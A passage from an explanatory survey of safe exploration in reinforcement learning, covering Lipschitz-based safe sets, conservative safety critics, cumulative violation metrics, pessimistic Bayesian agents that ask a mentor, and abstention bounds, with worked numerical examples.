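Much of these agents' information about hazards comes from the baseline and the data behind it. An agent can also extend that information to new places by assuming that safety changes gradually from place to place. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) applies this idea to a planetary rover with an algorithm called CoLSafe-MDP.

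Each location s has a safety score g(s), and the rover must never enter one with a score below h. The score can change by at most L per unit of distance, a property called Lipschitz continuity. If l(s') is a lower confidence bound on the score at a known location s', then a new location s is safe whenever

l(s') − L × distance(s, s') ≥ h

Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 and the score changes by at most 0.1 per metre. The rover has measured one location, and the lower confidence bound on that location's score is 0.8. A spot two metres away must then score at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the rover can treat it as safe without visiting it. Four metres away, the guaranteed score is only 0.4, which is too low. The rover can treat spots up to three metres away as safe. If further measurements raise the lower bound to 0.85, this distance increases to 3.5 metres.

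The algorithm adds a location to the safe set only if the rover can reach it from the current safe set and return through safe locations, so that it doesn't get trapped. The rover then explores by travelling to the least certain location from which the safe set might grow. Once the uncertainty in the safe set is low enough, the rover switches to collecting reward.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the rover never enters an unsafe location, even to learn that it is unsafe. This guarantee applies at every step, so it is stricter than a limit on expected cost per episode. In tests on grid worlds and real Martian terrain data, Murali and colleagues report that their algorithm found nearly three times as many safe locations as an older method, with no safety violations. The algorithm also needs much less computing power, because the time to process a new measurement doesn't grow with the number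 of earlier ones.

In exchange, the designer has to supply a set of safe starting locations, the exact effect of every action, and L. A wrong L can send the agent off the cliff. Suppose that in the cliff grid every floor cell scores 1, every cliff cell scores 0, and the threshold is 0.5. The score drops by 1 between a floor cell and an adjacent cliff cell, so L must be at least 1 per cell. With that L, a floor cell guarantees its neighbour a score of only 1 − 1 = 0, which is below the threshold, so the agent can never leave its starting set. If the designer sets L to 0.2 so that the agent can leave, it certifies the cliff as safe with a score of 0.8 and drives off. The method needs danger to increase gradually, as when ground gets steeper before it becomes impassable.

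Knowing the exact effect of every action is also a strong requirement. A motor fault could push the rover out of a certified location into one already known to be dangerous. The proof doesn't account for such deviations, which are the only thing the κ-operator accounts for.

### Can an agent do without the baseline?

Researchers have reduced what the agent must know beforehand, but it still needs some prior knowledge. The most recent example is *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents with several competing goals, such as speed and energy use. Its main algorithms need to know a strictly safe policy and its costs, and with high probability they keep every executed policy within the limits. This also works when the limits apply to the expected cost of individual steps, not just whole episodes.

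They then weaken the assumptions so that the agent knows a strictly safe policy but not what it costs. Zero violation remains possible if the agent estimates the costs conservatively from experience. Liu and colleagues had already shown the same for a single goal. This is useful because an engineer may trust a cautious rule-based driving controller without knowing its exact accident rate.

If the agent knows neither the policy nor its costs, the guarantee weakens to a constant bound on total violation, as it did in 2021. That result no longer requires the agent to know what a safe policy would cost, but the one-step example with two unknown actions still rules out anything better. CoLSafe-MDP also needs prior knowledge, since it replaces the baseline with a safe starting area and a known L. Other methods rely on different assumptions and either learn a cautious estimate of danger without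 a baseline or let the agent ask a mentor.

In Li and colleagues' result, the violations covered by the constant may also be spread unevenly over training. Their agent has to find a strictly safe policy in an initial estimation phase, so the violations can occur in the early episodes that a baseline would have protected.

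## Cautious cost estimates in simulated robots

Without a safe baseline or a known safe area, an agent has to learn what is dangerous while it trains. It can do this with a safety critic, a neural network that predicts how likely each action is to end in failure. Before each step, the agent rejects its intended action if the predicted risk is too high.

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) made a safety critic pessimistic, so that it tends to overestimate risk. The critic learns about danger only from a signal that is 1 when the agent fails and 0 otherwise, and a failure ends the episode. The method doesn't need a model of the robot's motion, a list of hazards or a fallback policy like SOOPER's.

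### How the critic learns

The critic's estimate Q_C(s, a) is roughly the probability that the episode will end in failure if the agent takes action a in state s. The critic learns it as it would an ordinary Q-value, using a replay buffer (a store of the agent's past steps). The target is 1 if the action leads straight to a failure, and otherwise it is the discounted estimate for the next state.

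The pessimism comes from an extra term in the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

α × [ average Q_C of the recorded actions − average Q_C of the current policy's actions ] + ½ × average squared error

The squared error pulls each estimate toward its target. The term in brackets lowers the estimates for actions in the buffer and raises them for actions the current policy would pick in the same states. If the policy favours an action it has rarely tried, the estimate for that action rises. Bharadhwaj and colleagues adapted this term from conservative Q-learning, which learns from a fixed dataset and uses the opposite sign to keep reward estimates low.

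If the estimates were in a table, the loss would have an exact solution:

Q_C(s, a) = target + α × (share of a in the policy / share of a in the buffer − 1)

Suppose a car has three actions in some state, each with a target of 0.1. The estimates below use α = 0.5, as in the experiments.

| Action | Share in the buffer | Share in the current policy | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 50% | 40% | 0.0 |
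| Keep speed | 40% | 40% | 0.1 |
| Accelerate | 10% | 20% | 0.6 |

The critic overestimates the average risk of what the policy would do, giving 0.16 instead of 0.1, but it doesn't overestimate the risk of every action. Its estimate for accelerating is six times the target because the policy now favours that action and there is little data on it. Its estimate for braking has fallen below the target.

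The correction measures how far the policy has moved from the data, which has no direct connection to danger. The correction may also reinforce itself. The buffer contains only actions that the agent carried out, so if the policy keeps proposing an action that the agent rejects, that action stays rare in the buffer and its estimated risk rises further, even if the first rejection was a mistake.

### How the agent rejects actions

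The designer sets χ, the accepted probability of failure per episode. Before each step, the agent draws an action from its policy and carries it out only if the predicted risk is at or below

(1 − γ) × (χ − failure rate in the previous round of training)

Otherwise it draws again. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.05 and a previous failure rate of 2%, the threshold is 0.0003, which is very strict because the estimate covers the whole rest of the episode. If the previous failure rate was above 5%, the threshold is negative and no action can pass. In the first round, the threshold is zero because the algorithm starts by assuming a failure rate of χ.

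An agent that kept drawing actions until one passed might never move, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues limit it to 100 draws. If none has passed by then, the agent takes the one with the lowest predicted risk. This must happen often early in training, when failures are frequent and the threshold is at or below zero. The agent will then take a dangerous action if all 100 candidates are dangerous, and the rule helps only if the critic already ranks them correctly.

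The policy itself also learns to avoid risk, because its updates maximise reward minus a penalty on predicted failure. The penalty grows while the predicted failure rate is above χ.

### What the critic needs before it can warn

Before the first failure, every failure signal in the buffer is 0, so the squared error pulls all the predictions toward zero. The only warnings come from the correction for unfamiliar actions, which does not distinguish harmless new actions from fatal ones. Bharadhwaj and colleagues say that an agent learning only from its own experience must fail a few times.

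How much experience the critic needs before it receives its first failure signal depends on what counts as a failure. In two of the experiments, an agent crosses an area with traps. It starts with a health of 25, loses 1 for every step in a trap, and fails when its health reaches zero, so it must spend 25 steps in traps before the critic receives a failure signal of 1. In an easier version, the critic received a penalty for every step in a trap, so it could learn from near misses. The method again had far fewer failures than the methods it was compared with.

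The designer can also supply examples. In the car version of the task, Bharadhwaj and colleagues put 1,000 steps into the buffer before training, each labelled safe or unsafe according to whether the car was in a trap. This reduced failures for every method they compared, most of all for their own. The labels serve the same purpose as the −100 that a designer could enter in the Q-table for the cliff grid, but a network can also apply them to similar states.

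### A bound that leaves out the early stage

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove a limit on the failure probability of each new policy. With high probability, it is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γm/(1 − γ)²

Here ζ is the error in measuring the previous failure rate from a limited number of episodes, and Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the added risk of the policy's actions. δ is the limit on how much the policy may change in one update, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. m is the largest change in risk that the new policy could cause in any one state.

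The last term accounts for the chance that a changed policy takes the agent to states the old data don't cover. If the pessimism, Δ, is large enough to cancel this term, the failure probability stays below χ.

With the settings in the experiments, this can't happen. The only value of m that can be guaranteed in advance is 2. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is then about 2,800, although no probability can exceed 1. Δ would have to be above 28 to cancel it, but it can't be more than 2 because the critic's estimates and the true risks all lie between 0 and 1. For a Δ of 0.5 to suffice, δ would have to be about 3,000 times smaller, and the policy would change very slowly.

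The proof also assumes that every action the agent carries out has passed the risk test. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the cap of 100 draws breaks this assumption early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate. They report that in their experiments the failure rate still stayed within its limit for most of training.

### Failures in five simulated tasks

Besides the two trap tasks, the experiments included two tasks in which a robot arm pushes a block and one in which a four-legged robot learns to walk. The arm fails if the block topples or leaves a marked area, and the walking robot fails if it falls. Walking was so difficult that every method began with a controller that could already keep the robot standing.

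Bharadhwaj and colleagues compared their method with four others, using four random seeds:

- A standard method with no safety mechanism.
- The same method with 10 points taken off the reward for each failure.
- Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which tries to keep expected cost within a limit at every policy update.
- A safety critic that bases its caution on the disagreement between 20 networks.

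The pessimistic critic had the lowest failure rates during training, up to 50% below those of earlier safe-exploration methods, and earned about the same reward or more. CPO and the 20-network critic also came close to zero failures, but later, so final results alone would not show the pessimistic critic's early advantage.

A stricter χ led to fewer failures and slower learning. Even with χ = 0 there were "quite a few failures", which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attributed to the critic's early errors. The average failure rate dropped below the chosen threshold after about 500 episodes. The κ experiments measured early performance over 100 episodes, far too few for this critic to become reliable.

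It is less clear that pessimism caused the improvement. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried α at 0.05, 0.5 and 5, a hundredfold range in the strength of the correction, and found nearly the same performance. Perhaps most of the benefit came from using a critic to reject risky actions, even without pessimism. A run with α = 0 would have tested this, but they don't report one.

### Pessimism in the choice of action

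*GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a method for robot arms that learn under human supervision, provides a cleaner test. The supervisor takes over when the robot seems about to go wrong. The robot gets 10 points for success and loses 1 for a safety violation or for an action that makes the supervisor step in.

Human operators are inconsistent about when they intervene. Zhang and colleagues showed two operators the same videos of failures five times each, and more than half of their interventions varied by over a third of a second. The same action in similar states can therefore lead to a penalty one time and not the next. To capture this variation, the critics predict quantiles of the possible returns for each action.

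At each step, the robot draws several candidate actions and takes the one with the best average over the lower quantiles, here the lowest 70%. Suppose a hard push has ten equally likely outcomes, of which seven are worth 10 points and three are worth −1. Its average is 6.7. A gentle push is worth 6 every time. An agent that goes by the full average pushes hard. Over the seven worst outcomes, however, the hard push averages only about 5.3, so the GAINS agent pushes gently. (The numbers are invented.)

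Zhang and colleagues then removed this rule and left the rest of the method unchanged, so the robot carried out whatever action its policy sampled. In a simulated task of arranging boxes, the success rate fell by 13.4%, and the robot committed an average of 28 more safety violations over all of training. The robot committed a violation when it left the workspace, moved too fast or collided with itself.

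This comparison isolates the effect of pessimism in the choice of action, which the κ-operator leaves unchanged. Both versions of GAINS also discard the highest predicted returns when they update the critics, so the 28 violations are in addition to any that pessimistic values prevented. The comparison covers one task and three random seeds. A human supervisor was watching, and the corrections came from an expert policy that Zhang and colleagues had trained beforehand, so we can't infer from the figure how many violations an unsupervised robot would avoid.

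Another of their tests shows that a method with fewer violations isn't always better. When they replaced the critics' loss function with a more common one, violations decreased, but the success rate fell by 30.7% because the robot had become too cautious to make much progress with the boxes.

### How early penalties make an agent timid

Mani and colleagues investigated this kind of timidity in 2025 and later proposed SHAPO's growing caution partly in response to it. They attribute the timidity to "primacy bias", a learning agent's tendency to be influenced too much by its earliest experiences. A new agent fails often, so much of what it first learns is about penalties. It then explores less, so it rarely collects the data that would correct these early lessons.

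They demonstrated this in a small grid world called Island Navigation, where an agent must reach a goal without stepping into the water, which ends the episode with a heavy penalty. The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to learn Q-values, here from an image of the grid. Each episode used one of four maps at random, so the agent couldn't just memorise a route.

After its early failures, the agent had low Q-values everywhere, including on dry land far from the water. It moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the episode timed out after 100 steps. It was safe, but it didn't reliably reach the goal.

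A network's values share parameters, so one penalty can lower the values of unrelated places. The agent is then less likely to run into new hazards, but only because it avoids almost everything. In a Q-table, low values would spread more slowly and less far.

Mani and colleagues then gave the agent one extra number, the distance from its cell to the nearest water. The agent learned low values next to the water and high values further away, explored more of the island, and found the best route. The penalties were the same as before, so early failures did lasting damage only when the agent couldn't tell which places the penalties applied to.

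Mani and colleagues tried to reduce primacy bias in a DQN agent by resetting it from time to time, so that it could start again without its early habits. With resets, the agent failed far more often during training and did not perform significantly better. This is probably because a reset also erases what the agent has learned about hazards, so it has to relearn some of them by failing.

Tight cost limits also make agents overly cautious. Mani and colleagues trained CPO with lower and lower limits on a task where a simulated hand turns a pen without dropping it. The number of drops fell each time, but at a limit of 0.01 the hand learned not to move at all, so they used 0.1 in their main experiments.

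### Telling the agent how close danger is

A real robot has no exact measure of its distance from danger, so Mani and colleagues train a network to estimate it. After each episode, they label every state with the number of steps from that state until the agent incurred a cost. If it incurred none, the label is the maximum, a horizon of 40 or 80 steps depending on the task. The network learns to predict how likely each label is for a given state.

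Suppose the agent has passed through a state ten times. Three times it failed two steps later, once it failed five steps later, and six times it stayed safe. The prediction for that state would be a 30% chance of failure at two steps, a 10% chance at five, and a 60% chance of no failure within the horizon. The agent receives these probabilities along with its usual observations.

Unlike the conservative critic, this network doesn't reject actions, and its training doesn't make it overestimate risk. The agent decides how to use the information, so any safe-learning method can use the network. The table shows the results when Mani and colleagues added it to four methods in the pen task, averaged over five random seeds. The percentages are calculated from their figures.

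| Method | Drops in training, without → with | Change | Return at the end, without → with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6,667 → 4,797 | −28% | 4,154 → 7,176 | +73% |
| TRPO-PID | 6,629 → 5,311 | −20% | 4,809 → 5,963 | +24% |
| SauteRL | 9,100 → 6,316 | −31% | 3,831 → 4,094 | +7% |
| CRPO | 5,752 → 4,626 | −20% | 7,893 → 8,800 | +11% |

All four methods dropped the pen less often and earned more reward. The results varied widely between seeds, particularly for reward, but the direction was the same each time. In a driving task, CPO's success rate rose from about 9% to 47%, and its total collision cost fell by about a quarter. In two navigation tasks, the cost rate fell less, by 7% for CPO, while CPO's return roughly doubled.

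These counts cover all of training, so they are direct evidence about total harm, but they don't show that the agents were safer at the beginning. The new network starts with random parameters and has to learn from the agent's failures. Even the best combination dropped the pen over 4,600 times.

Mani and colleagues also tested the conservative safety critic on the two navigation tasks. It kept cost lower than the comparison method but earned less reward. It learned considerably faster with the added safety information, so a cautious critic seems to benefit from a more detailed description of danger.

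The most promising result for a new agent is that the network can help on a task it wasn't trained on. Mani and colleagues trained it on a task in which a robot presses buttons, then used it without further training while a second robot learned to reach goals. The second robot learned faster and got its cost under the limit sooner than a CPO agent without the network. It had danger estimates from its first step, but they came from accidents another robot had already had. The two tasks have similar hazards, and Mani and colleagues changed the sensor readings to have the same format in both. Results improved further when they let the network continue learning on the new task.

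The short horizon is a weakness. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long one-way track that ends in an unsafe state. An agent at the entrance is already in serious danger, but the network classifies its state as safe because the accident is too many steps away.

### Measuring violations over a whole run

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, built a fast set of simulated robot tasks for comparing safe-learning methods. Besides the final results, they measure how far each method exceeds the cost limit while it trains. If d is the limit and C(t) is the cost per episode after t steps of training, the cumulative violation over a run of T steps is

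(1 / dT) × ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt

Cumulative violation is the average excess over the limit, as a fraction of the limit. Suppose the limit is 25 and an agent's cost is 75 per episode for the first tenth of training and 10 after that. Its excess is 50, or twice the limit, for a tenth of the time, so its cumulative violation is 0.2. The low costs later in the run don't cancel the early excess, just as in the "hard" violation that Yu and colleagues recommend.

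Tomilin and colleagues calculated this for four methods, each trained for 500 million steps with ten random seeds. PPOLag raises a penalty on cost while the agent is over the limit. PPOPID adjusts the same penalty with a feedback controller meant to reduce overshooting. P3O increases its penalty in steps after violations, and FOCOPS limits how much each update can change the policy.

The clearest result comes from Humanoid Velocity, in which a simulated human figure learns to move forward and incurs a cost for every time step it spends above the speed limit of 1.41 m/s.

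| Method | Final reward | Final cost (limit 25) | Over the limit during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | 2,443 | 12.0 | Yes |
| PPOPID | 2,416 | 14.3 | Yes, but less than PPOLag |
| P3O | 1,626 | 19.3 | Yes, by more than 25 on average |
| FOCOPS | 228 | 3.1 | No |

All four methods finished well within the limit, but three of them exceeded it earlier in the run. P3O's final cost of 19.3 does not reflect its average excess over the whole run, which was larger than the limit. An episode lasts at most 2,000 steps, so the run had at least 250,000 episodes, and the total excess was more than 6 million points of cost.

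Final scores are a poor guide to early safety because they measure only the last policy. PPOLag and PPOPID ended with almost the same reward and similar costs, but PPOPID violated the cost limit less during training in every task where either method violated it. This could be the most important difference between them for a robot that trains in the real world.

FOCOPS was the only one of the four that stayed within the limit throughout, but it earned less than a tenth of PPOLag's reward. This looks like the pen task, where the hand stopped dropping the pen once it had learned not to move, since a figure that barely moves forward can easily stay under a speed limit. Tomilin and colleagues also report that P3O learned to earn reward fastest on average. It also had the highest cumulative violation in every task except one.

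Whether a low violation means anything also depends on the task. In two of the eight tasks, no method ever exceeded the limit, but an agent that ignored cost also finished below it. In two others, where a robot pushes a block or circles a point, all four methods clearly exceeded the limit. Tomilin and colleagues explain that an agent has to discover which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it. The safety critic had the same difficulty before its first failure.

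Cumulative violation is still a crude measure of the early stage, because it weights every part of the run equally. Tomilin and colleagues record costs once every million steps, or about 500 full-length episodes of Humanoid Velocity, so their data don't show the first 100 episodes separately. Suppose an agent had a cost of 1,000 per episode during the first million steps and then stayed within the limit for the remaining 499 million. Its cumulative violation would be about 0.08, the same as that of an agent whose cost was 27 throughout.

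## When mistakes cannot be undone

Adding up violations over a training run makes sense only if the run can continue after each one. The robot on the cliff grid can start again after a fall, but there is no second attempt after a fatal car crash or surgical error.

Many learning guarantees allow mistakes as long as the average loss per step shrinks toward zero. That isn't enough when a mistake can't be undone. Suppose an agent that trains for T steps has a 1/√T chance of a fatal error at each step. The risk per step falls from 1% in a run of 10,000 steps to 0.1% in a run of a million, but the expected number of fatal errors, if the agent could continue after each one, rises from 100 to 1,000. To be safe, the agent has to keep its total risk over the run low.

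### Why trial and error fails

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the basic obstacle with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One of the agent's two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. As in the earlier cost-limit example with two unknown actions, no rule can guarantee the right choice, but here the agent cannot recover from the wrong one.

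Pessimism alone doesn't solve this, because both actions look equally bad. Suppose the agent also has a third action that earns little but that it knows is safe. A pessimistic agent will take that action forever. It avoids Hell but never learns which action leads to Heaven, much as an agent with low starting values can get stuck on the first action it tries.

The agent therefore needs information that doesn't come from its own trials. One source is a mentor, which is a person or trusted policy that the agent can hand a decision to.

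### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) combines pessimism with a mentor. The agent considers many world-models, each a complete hypothesis about how the environment works. Each world-model assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward, given the next action and everything that has happened so far. The agent gives each model a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so models that predict badly lose weight.

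At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It ranks the models by weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β, set by the designer.
2. For each policy, it finds the expected return under every model in this set and keeps the lowest figure.
3. It selects the policy for which this worst-case value is highest.
4. It decides whether to act on that policy or hand the step to the mentor.

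In symbols, with M^β for the set of models and V(π, ν) for the discounted return of policy π under model ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the policy is

π^β = argmax over π of [ min over ν in M^β of V(π, ν) ]

Heger's worst-case method never discards a bad outcome, however rare. Here the worst case covers only models that the agent still considers plausible, so it can become less severe as evidence rules models out.

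In the last step, the agent draws one world-model at random according to the weights, and one model of the mentor from a separate set of beliefs about how the mentor behaves. It then calculates the value of acting like that mentor in that world. The agent asks the mentor to act if this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

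### A two-model example

Suppose a delivery robot can drive around a frozen lake or across it. It has two world-models, which disagree about the ice. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Weight | Value of the road | Value of the ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: the ice holds | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Model B: the ice breaks | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.6 | 0.81 |

An agent that chooses by average value drives onto the ice. So does a pessimistic agent with β = 0.8, because model A alone has enough weight to fill its set of models. With β = 0.95, the agent must also include model B, which gives the ice a worst-case value of 0, so the agent takes the road.

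Without a mentor, the robot would never find out whether the ice holds. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the mentor would cross. It then has a 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% chance of drawing model A together with a mentor who crosses. In that case the mentor's route is worth 0.9, which is 0.3 more than the robot's worst-case value. If the random margin is spread evenly between 0 and 2, it is below 0.3 in 15% of cases, so the robot asks about 7% of the time (0.45 × 0.15). With any other draw, the mentor's route looks no better than the road, and the robot doesn't ask.

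If the mentor crosses the ice and it holds, the robot can rule out model B and cross by itself. If the mentor keeps choosing the road, the robot becomes more confident that the mentor avoids the ice, and it asks less often.

### No unprecedented events

Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem concerns any event E that has not happened yet, such as a robot driving onto thin ice. The probability that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is at most

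(1 − β) / w_E

Here w_E is the prior weight of a "doomsday model", a copy of the true environment except that all rewards are zero forever once E has happened.

The proof relies on the doomsday model and the true model making identical predictions until E happens. Evidence gathered before then cannot change their relative weights, and the true model's weight is unlikely to fall far. If β is close enough to 1, the doomsday model therefore stays in the agent's set. Any plan that causes E immediately then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses a different plan. If every plan has a worst-case value of zero, the agent asks the mentor.

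Pessimistic value estimates can protect the agent from a hazard before it has had an accident to learn from, and the designer doesn't have to define a catastrophe or list the hazards. The κ-operator, by contrast, could protect the robot only from hazards already in its table.

However, the required β can be extremely close to 1. If the doomsday model has a prior weight of one in a million and the designer accepts a 1% chance of failure, 1 − β must be 0.00000001. The agent then has to take very unlikely hypotheses seriously, including hypotheses in which something harmless is fatal. One example is a model in which all rewards stop at step 1,001. If that model is in the set at step 1,001, every action looks worthless, so the agent asks the mentor. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for an initial period, which could raise the weights of both the true model and the doomsday model.

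The theorem assumes that:

- The true environment is one of the agent's models and has a prior weight above zero.
- The set of models is rich enough to contain the doomsday model. This holds if a program can detect E within the limits on time and memory that define the set.
- Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the rewards the agent actually receives always stay above some small positive number.

The guarantee doesn't assume that the environment resets or that the current state contains all relevant information. But it doesn't cover events the mentor causes, and it covers only the first occurrence of an event. If the mentor once drives onto thin ice and survives, the guarantee no longer applies to the agent doing the same.

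### Catching up with the mentor

An agent this cautious might be useless, so Cohen and Hutter also proved a result about its performance. With probability 1, the value of the agent's policy in the long run is at least as high as that of the mentor's, and the probability of asking the mentor goes to zero. The result also assumes that the mentor's true policy is among the agent's models of the mentor.

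The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, for an average of 0.75. The agent learns to take the better action more than half the time, no matter how close β is to 1.

This result has two weaknesses for early learning. It gives no rate, so the agent could need the mentor for any length of time before its requests become rare. It also compares the agent with the mentor starting from the agent's current state. As Plaut and colleagues point out about guarantees of this kind, an agent already in Hell counts as successful because nobody could do better from there. Only the theorem about unprecedented events protects against getting there.

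The agent remains an idealisation because it requires too much computation. It must weigh every model in a set that is intended to be infinite, then plan against the worst. Cohen and Hutter approximate this with an algorithm that considers every possible future up to a fixed horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. If there are 4 actions, 10 observations and 2 rewards, each step has 80 possible results, so the algorithm must evaluate 80^459 futures. Cohen and Hutter hope that tractable approximations will keep some of the benefits.

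### Either keep asking or fail

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) obtains explicit rates without Bayesian calculation. In its model, the agent sees an input at each step and either acts or asks the mentor to show it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The agent's chance of surviving the whole run is the product of these probabilities, so a 99% chance at each of 100 steps gives about a 37% chance overall. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's.

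The agent never observes these probabilities, because one can see only whether a catastrophe happened. It learns entirely from the mentor's actions. To make this possible, Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization": an action the mentor took in a similar situation is nearly as safe as the one the mentor would take now. The difference in safety is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

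Even with this assumption, they proved that no algorithm works in general. If the share of steps on which the agent makes a request goes to zero as the run gets longer, the worst-case regret goes to 1. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain not to survive a run that the mentor is certain to survive.

The proof divides the range of inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent can't infer the safe action in one section from the safe actions in others. In a run with a million steps, 10,000 sections and L equal to 1, an agent that asks 1,000 times can ask in at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, and gets about 450,000 steps wrong. Each wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but after that many, the agent's chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000.

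Asking once in every section would solve this particular problem with 10,000 requests. But an adversary who knows how many requests the algorithm will make can always use more sections than that.

### When risk and requests can both fall

The counterexample works because the mentor's behaviour has no pattern across sections. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor follows a rule from a known class, and that this class is learnable in the ordinary setting where mistakes do no lasting harm. Either of two conditions is enough.

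One condition is a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. The other is a finite VC dimension together with "smooth" inputs. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a rule for each possible combination of answers. Inputs are smooth if no small region of the input space comes up far more often than its size would suggest.

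A mentor might brake whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance. The class of such rules has VC dimension 1, because no rule in it brakes for a far obstacle and drives on toward a near one. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can keep choosing distances in the gap between the farthest at which the mentor is known to brake and the nearest at which the mentor is known to drive on. With smooth inputs, fewer cases fall in that gap as it shrinks, so the agent can learn the rule.

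Under either condition, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of requests both go to zero as the run gets longer. The algorithm uses a standard learning method to propose an action and a distance test to decide whether the agent may take it. The learning method uses occasional random requests to track which rules fit the mentor.

### How distance triggers a request

The test compares the current situation only with recorded situations in which the mentor took the proposed action. If the nearest one is farther away than a threshold, the agent asks the mentor.

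Suppose the mentor has braked when an obstacle was 10 metres away and kept driving when one was 30 metres away, and the threshold is 3 metres.

| Current distance | Proposed action | Nearest case with that action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 m | Drive | 30 m | The agent drives |
| 20 m | Drive | 30 m | The agent asks |
| 12 m | Drive | 30 m | The agent asks |
| 12 m | Brake | 10 m | The agent brakes |

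The third row shows why the action matters. At 12 metres the situation is familiar, but only as one in which the mentor brakes.

The algorithm's learning method limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and its distance test limits how dangerous each one can be. If L is 0.001 per metre, a mistake within the 3-metre threshold adds at most 0.3 percentage points of risk, so five such mistakes add at most 1.5 points over the whole run.

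At the first step the agent has no recorded cases, so it must ask the mentor. Early in training it asks often, and it never tries an action that the mentor hasn't taken in a similar situation.

This depends on measuring similarity correctly. Plaut and colleagues discuss a spot on an X-ray that measures 3 mm or 3.1 mm. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, a good measure of similarity has to place the two cases far apart. The agent doesn't need to know L or how the measure works, but it needs accurate distances. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

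### Learning when the world does not reset

The 2024 model evaluates the agent and the mentor on the same inputs and considers only safety. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the approach to Markov decision processes in which the agent can't leave some states, the environment never resets, and the number of states may be infinite. They compare the total reward the agent and the mentor earn when both start from the same state and then act independently. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent ends up in Hell, the agent now falls behind by up to one point at every remaining step.

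The proof builds on the earlier result. Let R be a bound on the agent's added risk of catastrophe, summed over a run of T steps. The agent then loses at most (T + 1)R in reward. Roughly, this is because R limits the chance that the agent ends up somewhere worse than the mentor would, where it loses at most one point per step. With R = 0.02 and 10,000 steps, the agent loses at most about 200 points. Because R shrinks as runs get longer, the average loss per step goes to zero.

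The mentor's rule must again come from a learnable class. Local generalisation must now hold for the transition probabilities, so copying the mentor's action from a similar state must lead to similar next states.

Ignoring constants, the number of requests grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The following figures come from this formula.

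| Dimensions | Requests in a run of a million steps | Length of run at which 1% of steps need a request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 (3%) | 10^8 |
| 2 | 100,000 (10%) | 10^12 |
| 10 | 534,000 (53%) | 10^44 |

The bound on reward lost grows at nearly the same rate. With ten dimensions, which is few for a robot, the bound is almost useless over any realistic run. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely better than asking constantly when n is large, and say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect that giving the agent a set of recorded examples at the start would help considerably, because it would no longer have to make requests across the whole space.

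### Abstaining without a mentor

A mentor may not be available, so *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that can do nothing instead. The setting is a contextual bandit, in which the agent sees an input, makes one choice, receives a reward and moves on to an unrelated input. The agent already has a policy for the task, and in each round it either follows that policy (commits) or does nothing (abstains).

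Abstaining always gives a reward of 0, while the reward for committing is at most 1 and has no lower limit. An agent that abstains learns nothing about what would have happened if it had committed.

In the model, one input, the origin, is completely familiar, and committing there gives a positive reward. The reward can change by at most L per unit of distance, so committing at distance d from the origin can't lose more than Ld points. The agent can therefore limit its possible losses before it has tried anything.

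Suppose an input lies farther than r from the origin with probability 1/r, for any r above 1. Most inputs are then fairly close, but one in a thousand is more than 1,000 units away, and the average distance is infinite. If the reward falls steadily with distance, an agent that always commits in the first round has an infinite expected loss. Liaw and Plaut prove this for every input distribution with an infinite average distance. Standard bandit algorithms begin by trying every option, so they always commit in the first round.

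No algorithm, however cautious, can make its average regret go to zero if every input's distance from the origin equals the number of rounds in the run. The agent can't safely find out whether committing is good or terrible, so it either risks a huge loss or gives up a possible reward at every round.

Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm works as follows:

1. It draws a trusted region around the origin with a radius of ln T, where T is the number of rounds, and always abstains outside it.
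2. It divides the region into small bins and keeps a separate average reward for each.
3. Inside a bin, it commits until the data show with high confidence that committing there is harmful. After that it always abstains in that bin.

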